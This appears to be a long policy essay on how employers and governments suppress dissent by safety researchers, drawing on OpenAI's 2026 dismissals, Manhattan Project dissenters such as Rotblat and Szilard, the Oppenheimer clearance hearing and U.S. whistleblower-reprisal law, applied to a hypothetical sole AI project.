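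The letter also deals with rumours. On 1 September the news site The Information had published an article about a new OpenAI technique that might make models harder to monitor. The three say they were not the article's source and do not know who was, and that it damaged their own efforts to limit such techniques. They had also heard of an accusation about sharing a board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised the accusation with them. They add that they did not tell the press about their dismissals.

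The two accounts are at least partly compatible. OpenAI could have had a clear general policy on sensitive information but not yet have written rules for this investigation. Someone in Korbak's position could then have broken the general policy while doing what the job required. The disappearing messages do not settle much. They might indicate concealment or an ordinary privacy habit, and any that have disappeared can no longer be checked.

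A company may also have good reasons for not publishing its evidence, since the details could reveal the secrets it wants to protect, but that does not explain why it would withhold them from the people it was accusing. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not. Outsiders cannot tell from the public evidence whether the company was punishing misconduct or using it as a pretext.

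In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for sensitive material, and that this was normal at OpenAI then. The company could reply that his dismissal should have taught everyone to be more careful. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product. It said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

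### A known price and an uncertain rule

From the exit agreements, departing employees could at least see what they stood to lose by speaking. They could read the terms, ask a lawyer and decide once, and those who refused to sign knew the worst that could happen. After the 2026 dismissals, current staff had to decide again each time they wanted to contact an outsider. Korbak and colleagues write that if people can suddenly lose their jobs for normal conduct, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

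Suppose the researcher in the earlier example wants to send an evaluator a technical explanation and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the company will later treat it as misconduct and dismiss her. If rival laboratories are hiring, dismissal would cost her $250,000, so sending the explanation has an expected cost of $12,500. In a sole project, dismissal would cost her $3.75 million, so the expected cost is $187,500. If she thinks sending it is worth $50,000, she sends it in the first case but not in the second.

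If her estimate is right, 19 of every 20 messages she holds back would have been acceptable to the company. An uncertain rule therefore suppresses a lot of communication that nobody wanted to forbid, especially where dismissal would harm the employee most. It also affects people who do not want to criticise anyone. An engineer helping an evaluator to read a log file may become as cautious as one who thinks the company is reckless.

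This effect is much the same whether or not the three leaked secrets. Even if they did, their colleagues do not know which messages were the problem, so they can avoid repeating the mistake only by avoiding outsiders. The colleagues also knew what kind of people had lost their jobs. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders look at them.

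Clear rules would not necessarily allow more speech. A total ban on outside contact would be clear, and a classified project might come close to imposing one. Its staff would have to guess less, because they could see from document labels what they could not share. The three researchers want both written rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations and the informal, "high-trust" contact they had before. It may be hard to have both, since lawyers writing the rules might forbid much of what managers used to tolerate.

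### What held the company back

The press could put a lot of pressure on OpenAI over the exit agreements because they were written documents. Reporters could quote the clause, Altman could not defend it, and anyone could check afterwards whether the company had dropped it. Competition for staff probably added to the pressure. Recruits choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic would value OpenAI's equity less if the company could cancel it after it vested. Current staff also had an interest in keeping vested equity safe, because they expected to leave some day.

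On the day news of the dismissals broke, one campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) complained that Altman was calling for slower development while "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe." By 9 October OpenAI had said publicly that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to give outside evaluators lasting access, preserving monitorability and protecting open discussion. It also shared with NPR an internal memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

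But OpenAI continued to defend the dismissals themselves. Reporters had only an accusation without details and three denials, with no clause to quote. Public pressure could make the company repeat its promises but could not show whether it had already broken them. An employer that wants to discourage employees from speaking out may therefore find an unexplained dismissal safer than a written agreement.

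In a letter dated 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it had been a reason to dismiss them. According to Constantin, they also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but a group of legislators cannot compel a company to answer a letter. They had noticed that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter left out its own employees' warnings about poor monitoring of model tests.

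Of the three researchers, Korbak had worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. People with such experience can sign a public letter against a former employer with some confidence that others will still want to hire them. OpenAI also has to compete with Anthropic for safety researchers, which gives it a reason to show that it tolerates disagreement.

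A sole project would have no competitors for its staff, so its reputation with recruits might matter less. If the project were classified, it could also avoid much press coverage, because a former employee who gave its exit papers to a reporter might be committing a crime rather than breaking a contract. Congress could still ask questions, perhaps in closed session, and the politicians in charge of a state project would still have to face voters.

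Some of the pressures towards secrecy might weaken too. OpenAI guards its model designs partly because competitors would copy them, and a sole project would have no domestic competitor. A state-run project might also find it harder than a company to demand lifelong silence about unclassified matters, because the right to free speech restricts the government. A project that paid only salaries could not threaten to take away departing employees' equity.

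Outside evaluators, however, would become more dependent on the project. METR can lose OpenAI's trust and still work with other AI companies. If there were only one project, an evaluator that annoyed the project's managers could lose all access to the most advanced models, and might become as cautious as the staff about what it asked and published.

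## Dissent inside the Manhattan Project

The closest historical case to a sole AI project is the Manhattan Project, the only organisation in the United States building an atomic bomb during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves ran it for the army. Scientists designed the bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico, worked out how to make plutonium at the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago, and produced uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Groves insisted on *compartmentalisation*, telling people only what they needed to know for their jobs, so many workers did not know they were making a bomb. In 1945 dozens of the scientists who did know objected to how the government planned to use it. They had no competitor to join, and secrecy law kept them from appealing to the public.

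### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with a British team under James Chadwick. Rotblat had started work on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat was shocked but stayed for months. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he dates his decision to leave to October, when Chadwick told him of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb.

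Chadwick warned Rotblat that leaving would cause trouble with the Americans. Rotblat also needed a release from the intelligence officers, who showed Chadwick a thick file portraying Rotblat as a spy. According to the file, he had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been visiting someone in Santa Fe for reasons unrelated to the project. Chadwick had given him permission, but the visits broke a security rule. The agents had, however, included dates and conversations that Rotblat could show were false.

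The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The New York Review of Books reported in 2005 that security officials had threatened to arrest him if he did. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

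Nothing suggests that Rotblat's departure slowed the project, which tested its first bomb less than seven months later. He had been measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission, a small part of a huge programme. In the earlier game between a researcher and her managers, a researcher the managers could do without still had some influence if she could resign in public. Rotblat lost that influence when he promised to stay silent. His colleagues thought he was going home for his family, so his departure gave them no reason to ask whether they should leave too. The public apparently did not learn his reasons until the 1985 article.

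Rotblat also had a job to go to, which an American colleague in the same field might not have had. His biographer, Brown (2025), explains in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that Chadwick wanted him in Liverpool to revive research there and to collate the nuclear data that British scientists were bringing home from the Manhattan Project. Brown calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's own account. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, relays Brown's argument that Rotblat's superiors partly pushed him out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to go home to Paris, where their former boss was a Communist. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing the non-British members of his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship.

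Rotblat may have wanted to leave for moral reasons while Chadwick had diplomatic reasons to let him. If so, Rotblat's case is even weaker evidence that an ordinary staff member could have left. Leaving also had lasting consequences for Rotblat. According to the Nuclear Museum, the accusation of spying kept him out of the United States until 1964.

### Why the others stayed

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany. He writes that they most often said they stayed out of curiosity, because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work before debating its use. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand would harm their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most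 of the scientists were content to let others decide what happened to their work. His account is an impression based on his memory of conversations decades earlier.

Only scientists' fear for their careers clearly depended on who else was hiring. People who wanted to see this bomb explode would not have left for a rival bomb laboratory. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that the physicist Richard Feynman later said, rather ruefully, that in the race to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined.

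The scientists also lacked facts that might have changed their minds. Groves recorded in minutes from May 1943 that the committee favoured using the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Makhijani, who interviewed veterans of the project, found that the scientists had known nothing of this. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's post that Groves tried to limit the news that Germany had no serious bomb programme, to keep the scientists working. But ignorance explains only part of their behaviour, since everyone knew by May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and almost everyone stayed.

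### The Franck Report

Most of the organised dissent came from Chicago, where the main technical problems were largely solved and people had more time to think. The army ordered the scientists there to meet only in twos and threes. Younger staff held seminars anyway, but one of them, John Simpson, later recalled not knowing that senior colleagues were discussing the same questions. Compartmentalisation had kept people with similar worries apart, even within the same laboratory.

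The scientists' one official route to the government was the Interim Committee, which the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had set up to advise on atomic energy. Its scientific panel consisted of Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Compton also ran the Met Lab, and he briefed his staff there about the committee on 2 June, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Byers thinks he did not tell them that the committee had agreed the day before to recommend immediate use of the bomb. The scientists were therefore about to argue against advice that the committee had already given.

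Seven Manhattan Project scientists, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, finished a report on 11 June 1945. They made six copies, each marked secret, with a warning that showing it to an unauthorised person was illegal. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, argued that other countries would soon learn to build nuclear weapons and that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. They also argued that other nations would not trust the United States to negotiate an agreement if it used the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement looked unlikely, they thought it might be better to postpone even a demonstration, because that would delay the start of the race.

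The objections were technical as well as moral. Franck and colleagues predicted that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. They also warned that the United States could not monopolize the raw materials, which Groves was secretly trying to do.

Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June with a covering memo. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) describes the memo as raising doubts about the report but urging Stimson to study it. Byers thinks Compton meant to weaken the report's effect. Compton assured Stimson that the scientific panel would consider the report within days, and wrongly claimed that it had left out two considerations in favour of using the bomb. Whatever he intended, Compton disagreed with the report and sat on the panel that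 would judge it.

The panel answered on 16 June in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Nuclear Museum, 1945). Its members acknowledged an obligation to use the weapons to help save American lives. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but they recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before it was used. The Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice on 21 June.

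Stimson heard at least the dissenters' main arguments, which his assistant George Harrison set out for him on 26 June. The next day Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, wrote a memorandum asking for Japan to be warned. Bard sat on the Interim Committee and so did not need Compton to speak for him, but he had no more success than the Chicago scientists.

That suggests a better route to Stimson would not have been enough. Gordon Arneson, the committee's secretary, later told WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Stimson never really wavered in believing the country should use the bomb. In Arneson's words, one had to go through "all the rigmarole of getting opinions". Officials heard the objection much as the Johnson administration later heard its in-house sceptics on Vietnam. Dissenters might have had a better chance in 1943, when Groves and his colleagues first discussed targets,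 but they did not know about the discussion.

### The Szilard petition

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had already tried to reach two presidents. Albert Einstein wrote to Franklin Roosevelt on his behalf, but Roosevelt died in April 1945 with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then took a memo to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to show it to Harry Truman.

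In July Szilard circulated a petition asking Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war (Szilard, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*). After 59 people at the Met Lab had signed it, he rewrote it to win broader support. In the final version, Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*, the signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had first published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

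Szilard and 69 others signed this version on 17 July. They ranged from the Met Lab's assistant director and the physicist Eugene Wigner to junior chemists and research assistants, and included two soldiers from an army unit of technicians, who could hardly have resigned. Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee, Szilard and J. J. Nickson, signed the petition to the president, although the committee had put its objections in a secret report.

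Szilard sent copies of the first version of his petition to colleagues at the other sites. In Szilard (1945), *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he conceded that the petition might have little chance of changing events but wanted a large number of scientists to go on record. He wrote that many of the scientists blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though Germans who spoke out had risked their lives and liberty. The scientists could protest "without incurring any such risks", although they might annoy the people in charge. The comparison came from his experience in the early 1930s, when Germans he knew asked what good it would do to oppose something if they only lost their influence by it, as he recalled in Szilard (1968), *Reminiscences*.

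Szilard underestimated the risk to himself. On the day Szilard wrote the letter, Groves asked Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, what he and Szilard had discussed at a meeting in 1943. Dannen (1995) points out in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* that if Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness".

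The petition did not get far at the other sites. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it spread quickly at Oak Ridge until the military stopped it, on the grounds that it implied the project had a usable weapon. Almost any objection to using the bomb would have implied the same. Edward Teller had meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it. Teller recalled him saying that scientists had "no business to meddle in political pressure of that kind". Compartmentalisation also reduced the number of possible signers, because only people who knew about the bomb could object to its use.

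Groves had insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August, by which time the army had its orders, dated 25 July, to drop the bomb. An assistant in Stimson's office then filed it as secret. The Nuclear Museum concludes that neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, and Burr agrees about Truman. Nobody who handled the petition had a deadline for answering it, so Groves could defeat it by waiting, without having to refuse it.

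The public could not read *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) either. A stamp on Szilard's file copy shows that the Atomic Energy Commission cancelled its classification in July 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima.

### The Chicago poll

Compton also had his staff vote on what to do with the bomb. In mid-July Farrington Daniels, who ran the Met Lab under Compton, sent the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups. Each voter put a number in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported that about two-thirds of the academic staff had voted, not counting the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, which he had left out.

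| Proposed policy | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most likely to bring a quick surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
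| Hold a public demonstration but make no military use of the bomb | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both officials who wanted to use the bomb and dissenters could cite the vote. Sixty-one percent had voted for some kind of military action in Japan, but 72 percent wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before full use of the bomb, and only 15 percent had chosen the policy closest to what the government did. The ballot also left unclear whether a "military demonstration" could mean destroying a town. This gave whoever passed the result on a lot of freedom to interpret it, and it went to Compton, who had joined in the panel's advice a month earlier.

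The poll is still useful evidence that people who had signed nothing had reservations. It was anonymous, which made it safer than a petition, but it also asked different questions, so it cannot show how many people had not signed out of fear. Colleagues elsewhere could not learn from the result at the time, because the questions were secret and Daniels had every copy returned and destroyed. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal founded by project veterans, later published the result (Ptak, 2008).

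### What happened to the dissenters

Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two lists of its signers in the same archive folder, apparently from late 1945 and late 1946. Officials had marked each person as "Important" or "Not Important" and had often noted when they left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but the lists don't show what anyone did with them. The Nuclear Museum reports that few signers kept working in the weapons industry. Many could not get a security clearance, while others did not want to make bombs.

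A letter that Groves wrote in November 1946 is clearer evidence of how the scientists' position had changed. Shortly before handing over to the new Atomic Energy Commission, he told its chairman, David Lilienthal, that he had cleared some people despite doubts about their loyalty, mostly those "whose particular scientific or technical knowledge was vital" to the project. Now that the FBI could investigate staff, he saw no reason why the commission could not remove them.

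Lilienthal replied that Groves could not have thought these people very dangerous, since he had kept many of them long after Hiroshima. Groves answered that removing people was slow. Wellerstein reads the exchange as two officials trying to avoid blame, and can only guess which scientists Groves meant. But the letter fits the earlier game's prediction, since Groves had tolerated people he distrusted while he needed their skills and wanted to be rid of them once he did not.

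### How far the comparison goes

The Chicago scientists' dispute was about whether and how to use a bomb that everyone involved expected to kill people, not about a declaration that it was safe. Oppenheimer could tell Teller that the bomb's use was a political question on which scientists had no special authority. He could not have said that about a test result, so safety researchers who dispute one might find it easier to get a hearing. They could also ask for another test, whereas no experiment in 1945 could have settled whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. But how much risk to accept is also a political question, and managers could use Oppenheimer's argument against a researcher who thinks a 1 percent chance of disaster is too high.

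Loyalty was also unusually strong. American soldiers were dying in the Pacific, and even the signers of the petition accepted that atomic attacks might be effective. People who put off their objections could expect the war to end soon. Staff in a peacetime AI project might feel less obliged to keep quiet, even during a race with a foreign rival. They would also have less reason to expect waiting to help, because a race between countries has no obvious end.

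The scientists could speak publicly again after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 revealed their work. Many returned to universities and campaigned over who would control atomic energy. They opposed the May-Johnson bill, which they feared would leave the military in charge, and supported Senator Brien McMahon's bill for a civilian commission. Truman signed McMahon's bill in August 1946. Robert Bacher, a physicist from Los Alamos, was one of the five commissioners who sent Congress *The Initial Report of the Commission* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1947) in January 1947.

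In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, asked permission to publish it as part of the campaign. The officer who forwarded his request thought the scientists wanted to show that they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell. Szilard had been right that going on record could matter even when it did not change the decision.

Months after the war, the Manhattan Project could still decide which of its critics' arguments the public read. It allowed the Franck Report to be published only with cuts. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the original with the version that the *Bulletin* printed in May 1946 and found that the censors had removed some technical details, but also political passages with no bearing on security. With some difficulty, he made out one sentence under the ink, in which the authors feared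 that a surprise attack would make other nations see the United States as a new Germany.

The campaign put civilians in charge, but it did not win the international control that Franck and colleagues had wanted most, and the new commission went on making bombs. The campaign also came too late to affect Hiroshima. Dissenters from a sole AI project could run a similar campaign only if the public knew what the project was doing and universities or other employers would hire them. They might win reforms, but they could not undo the harm from a model that the project had already wrongly declared safe.

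## The Oppenheimer hearing and the power to withdraw a clearance

The law that the scientists campaigned for in 1946 put atomic energy under a civilian commission and let it decide who could see atomic secrets. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission used this power to withdraw the clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war and had become the government's best-known scientific adviser. The case against him included advice that the government had asked him to give. A state-run AI project could likewise withdraw a senior safety researcher's clearance partly because of advice it had requested.

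### A licence to practise

An employer can ask the government to clear someone but cannot grant the clearance. One agency investigates the person, and an agency authorized to adjudicate then decides whether she is eligible. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, other agencies must generally accept that decision, so a cleared engineer can change employers without repeating the process. To see a particular secret, she must also have a *need to know*, meaning a work-related reason. Managers can therefore keep her away from a project without changing her clearance, by deciding that she has no need to know about it.

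Someone who loses an ordinary job can apply for another, but a researcher who loses her clearance usually becomes ineligible on the same day for every cleared job in the government and at its contractors. The system that makes clearances portable also makes a revocation visible to other agencies, which must record revocations in a shared database and check it before they clear anyone. Another agency could still clear her, but its officials would know that somebody had already judged her a risk.

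This happened to William Greene in 1953. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) describes how he joined a defence contractor as a junior engineer in 1937, rose to run it, and helped to develop a flight simulator that the Navy used for years. The government had cleared him three times. When it revoked his clearance, the firm let him go, and he could not find other work as an aeronautical engineer. The Court ruled in his favour because neither Congress nor the president had authorised officials to end his career on the word of people he could not question.

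A researcher dismissed from a sole AI project would have no rival laboratory to join, with or without a security clearance. But she might still join an outside evaluator, a weapons laboratory or the staff of a congressional committee, and question the project's safety declarations from there. If the evidence was classified, she would need a clearance for any of these jobs, and the government could keep her out of them by revoking it.

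### The charges and the votes

In November 1953 William Borden, until recently the chief aide to Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Dwight Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secrets. In December Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Oppenheimer that his clearance was suspended and that he could quietly resign his post as a consultant. Oppenheimer refused because resigning would have meant agreeing that he was unfit to serve, and he asked for a hearing.

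Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, his donations to left-wing causes, and a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about a friend who had approached him about passing information to the Soviet Union. The last charge concerned the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the commission's General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, had advised against a crash programme to build one. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. The commission accused Oppenheimer of continuing to oppose the project after that order and of discouraging other scientists from joining it.

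Three men heard the case in April and May 1954: Gordon Gray, a university president and former army secretary; Thomas Morgan, a retired businessman; and Ward Evans, whom Time's *The Atom* described as a 71-year-old professor emeritus of chemistry. All three found Oppenheimer loyal, but Gray and Morgan voted against restoring his clearance. They thought he had disregarded security rules, was open to influence and had been less than candid with them. They also found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. They thought more scientists would have joined the work if he had shown enthusiasm for it, though they did not conclude that he had urged people to stay away.

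Evans dissented. He pointed out that the commission had most of the same information when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, and that Oppenheimer was less of a risk now than he had been then. He wrote that refusing to clear him would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country."

The commissioners voted 4–1 against Oppenheimer on 29 June. Their majority opinion dropped the hydrogen bomb as a reason and relied on his associations and defects of character. The Caltech magazine *Engineering and Science* noted that the commission had known about the associations and behaviour for many years, and that the only two scientists among the judges, Evans and commissioner Henry Smyth, had dissented. Smyth (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, agreed that Oppenheimer was "completely loyal" and did not believe he was a security risk.

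The board and the commission gave different reasons for the same result, so nobody can say how much the hydrogen-bomb advice counted. For other advisers, the final reasons may have mattered less than the charge itself, which showed that officials might one day search an adviser's past technical advice for signs of disloyalty and count a lack of enthusiasm against them.

The Atomic Energy Commission insisted that Oppenheimer "had a just hearing", in which four lawyers represented him and he could cross-examine every witness. But the board had spent a week before the hearing reading FBI files with the commission's lawyer, and Oppenheimer's side could not see much of that material. The FBI had also listened in on his conversations with his lawyers.

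In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the commission's powers, vacated the decision. She found that the process had been flawed and had broken the commission's own regulations. She also said that evidence of both the bias in the process and Oppenheimer's loyalty had grown over the years, and that the commission's leaders seemed to have been less concerned with protecting secrets than with discrediting him in the debate over nuclear weapons. She did not decide whether he should have kept his clearance. Oppenheimer had died 55 years earlier, so the order could repair only his reputation.

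### What Oppenheimer kept and what he lost

Oppenheimer's contract as a consultant was due to run out on 30 June 1954, the day after the vote, and the commission could have let it lapse. A commissioner in the majority, quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, said they had not done so because reports from Los Alamos on "the most intimate details" of the fission and thermonuclear programmes had continued to reach Oppenheimer, and other scientists could consult him about them. Time reported that the hearing board had also found that other government departments would go on clearing him unless the commission cancelled his clearance. Letting the contract lapse would have ended only his part-time job, so the commission had to revoke his clearance to end his influence.

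Oppenheimer lost very little money. He had directed the Institute for Advanced Study since 1947, and he stayed until 1966. Its trustees, who included Strauss, reappointed him in the autumn of 1954. Few dissenters will have a better outside option. Yet he could no longer read classified reports or discuss secret work with the people doing it, and in later years he said little in public about weapons policy. A safety researcher who could leave for a professorship would be in a similar position, except that her knowledge of the models would go out of date much faster than his knowledge of bombs.

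Other scientists were alarmed. On 3 June the Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by veterans of the bomb project, said the security system was "now motivated more by the risks of politics than the risks of disclosure", according to Papers Past's *Protest by U.S. Scientists*. The federation's University of Illinois chapter predicted in its newsletter that physicists willing to work for the government would soon be accused of having associated with Oppenheimer. The board had expected such complaints. In its report, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) printed in its magazine, the board called scientists "ill-advised" to treat a reasonable inquiry into one man as an attack on them all.

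His supporters made these predictions within weeks of the board's report, and no one appears to have counted how many scientists turned down government work or softened their advice because of the case. Some prominent scientists did neither. Isidor Rabi and Hans Bethe had both testified for Oppenheimer, and both later advised Eisenhower on science. In 1958 Bethe led a study of whether the country could safely agree to stop nuclear tests, an idea Strauss disliked. But Rabi and Bethe were famous and had university chairs, and a junior chemist's decision to keep quiet would have left no record.

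### Who can review a revocation today

Greene had won because nobody had authorised the procedure that ended his career. Courts have since become much less willing to question clearance decisions themselves, mainly because of the Supreme Court's ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed, and his past drinking, and then removed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears complaints from federal employees. The Court held that the board could review whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and whether it had followed the right procedure, but not whether its reasons for the denial were sound.

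Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". An agency may grant one only when doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security, so it can refuse because of a doubt, without proving that the person is dangerous. The doubt need not concern anything the person has done. Blackmun gave the example of having a close relative in a hostile country, which could apply to many AI researchers.

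Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a paper for the Law Library of Congress, argues that *Egan* was originally about what Congress meant in a civil-service statute, and that officials have stretched it to claim almost unchecked presidential power. The Court said that judges were reluctant to intrude "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress could therefore try to give the staff of an AI project an independent review. Without one, a dissenter would have little hope in court. *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, an essay on the *Yale Law Journal*'s website, finds that it is nearly impossible to get a judge to review an individual decision on its merits, though it adds that several judges in Washington have seemed open to reconsidering.

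Whistleblowers have some protection inside the executive branch. President Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19, *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), forbids officials to take away a clearance in reprisal for a protected disclosure. Reporting "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" is protected if the employee tells a supervisor, an inspector general or another official on the directive's list, but not if they tell a reporter or an outside evaluator. An agency's inspector general can investigate a reprisal and recommend that the agency reconsider. If that fails, the employee can ask for a review by a panel of three inspectors general from other agencies, which can also only make recommendations. The directive creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

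Congress enacted a similar ban in 2014 and later extended it to contractors' employees, so it would cover the staff of a company that ran a classified AI project. Under the U.S. Code, an employee has 90 days to appeal to her own agency and must show that her disclosure contributed to the decision. The agency can still win by showing that it would have made the same decision without the disclosure, and whoever hears the appeal must give "the utmost deference" to the agency's view of the threat. If she wins, the agency has to restore her position as far as it reasonably can, and it may also owe her back pay and up to $300,000 in damages.

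Under this law, an AI researcher could not appeal a suspension that an agency imposed during an investigation unless it lasted more than a year, and the head of the agency could extend the suspension. A project could suspend her the week she objected to a model and restore her access after training the next one, without giving her a hearing.

The final appeal goes to the director of national intelligence, and the law rules out review by a court. Since October 2026 the director, Jay Clayton, has also led the administration's Super Intelligence Force. The force only coordinates policy, but if the government turned it into a sole AI project with Clayton still in charge, he would hear appeals from people who said his own project had punished them.

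### How complaints have fared

Nobody seems to publish figures for clearance reprisals alone, but an unfinished review by the intelligence agencies' own watchdog covered reprisals of all kinds. The Daily Beast's *US intelligence shut downs damning report on whistleblower retaliation* reported that the reviewers had looked at 190 claims at six agencies and found only one in which the agency's investigators sided with the whistleblower. That case took 742 days. The watchdog's acting head stopped the review after learning that one of its inspectors was himself a whistleblower with a case in progress. This is a fair reason to treat the review's judgements with care, but less reason to doubt its counts. Whistleblower Network News' *National security whistleblowers systemic failures and broken promises exposed in leaked report* adds that the claims dated from 2010 to 2016 and that the agencies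 had investigated only 61 of them.

Results at the FBI look much the same. The Washington Times (2023) reported that one of the 122 reprisal cases before the Justice Department in 2022 ended in a finding of reprisal and two ended in settlements.

In the six months to the end of March 2026, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community received five new requests for an outside panel, closed three and still had 28 under evaluation, according to its *Semiannual Report* (2026). It partly upheld one reprisal claim, from an employee who had twice missed promotion, and rejected at least four others, including one from a contractor who said that officials had cut off access to their computer systems as punishment.

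The success rate could be low even if investigators are unbiased, because some people who are about to lose a job for good reasons will claim reprisal, and motives are hard to prove. But fear of retaliation should raise the rate, because people with weak cases would be the first to keep quiet. It did so with the harassment charges that Dahl and Knepper studied. So either many people who complain have little left to lose, or the standard of proof is very hard to meet.

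The reason hardly matters to someone deciding whether to object. Suppose the researcher who stood to lose $3.75 million in a sole project had the same chance of redress as the 61 people whose claims the agencies investigated. That chance would be worth about $60,000 to her, and less if she had to wait two years. Delay is common even in ordinary cases. *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that inspectors general at six intelligence agencies took between 113 and 410 days on average to close an investigation.

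### Critics and their employers, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 President Trump ordered every agency to revoke the clearances of a list of people, saying their access was no longer in the national interest. ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) lists Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Liz Cheney among them. The order also covered Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. A researcher in a classified project could not show her evidence to a lawyer who had no clearance, so when the government revoked Zaid's, it also made it harder for his clients to complain.

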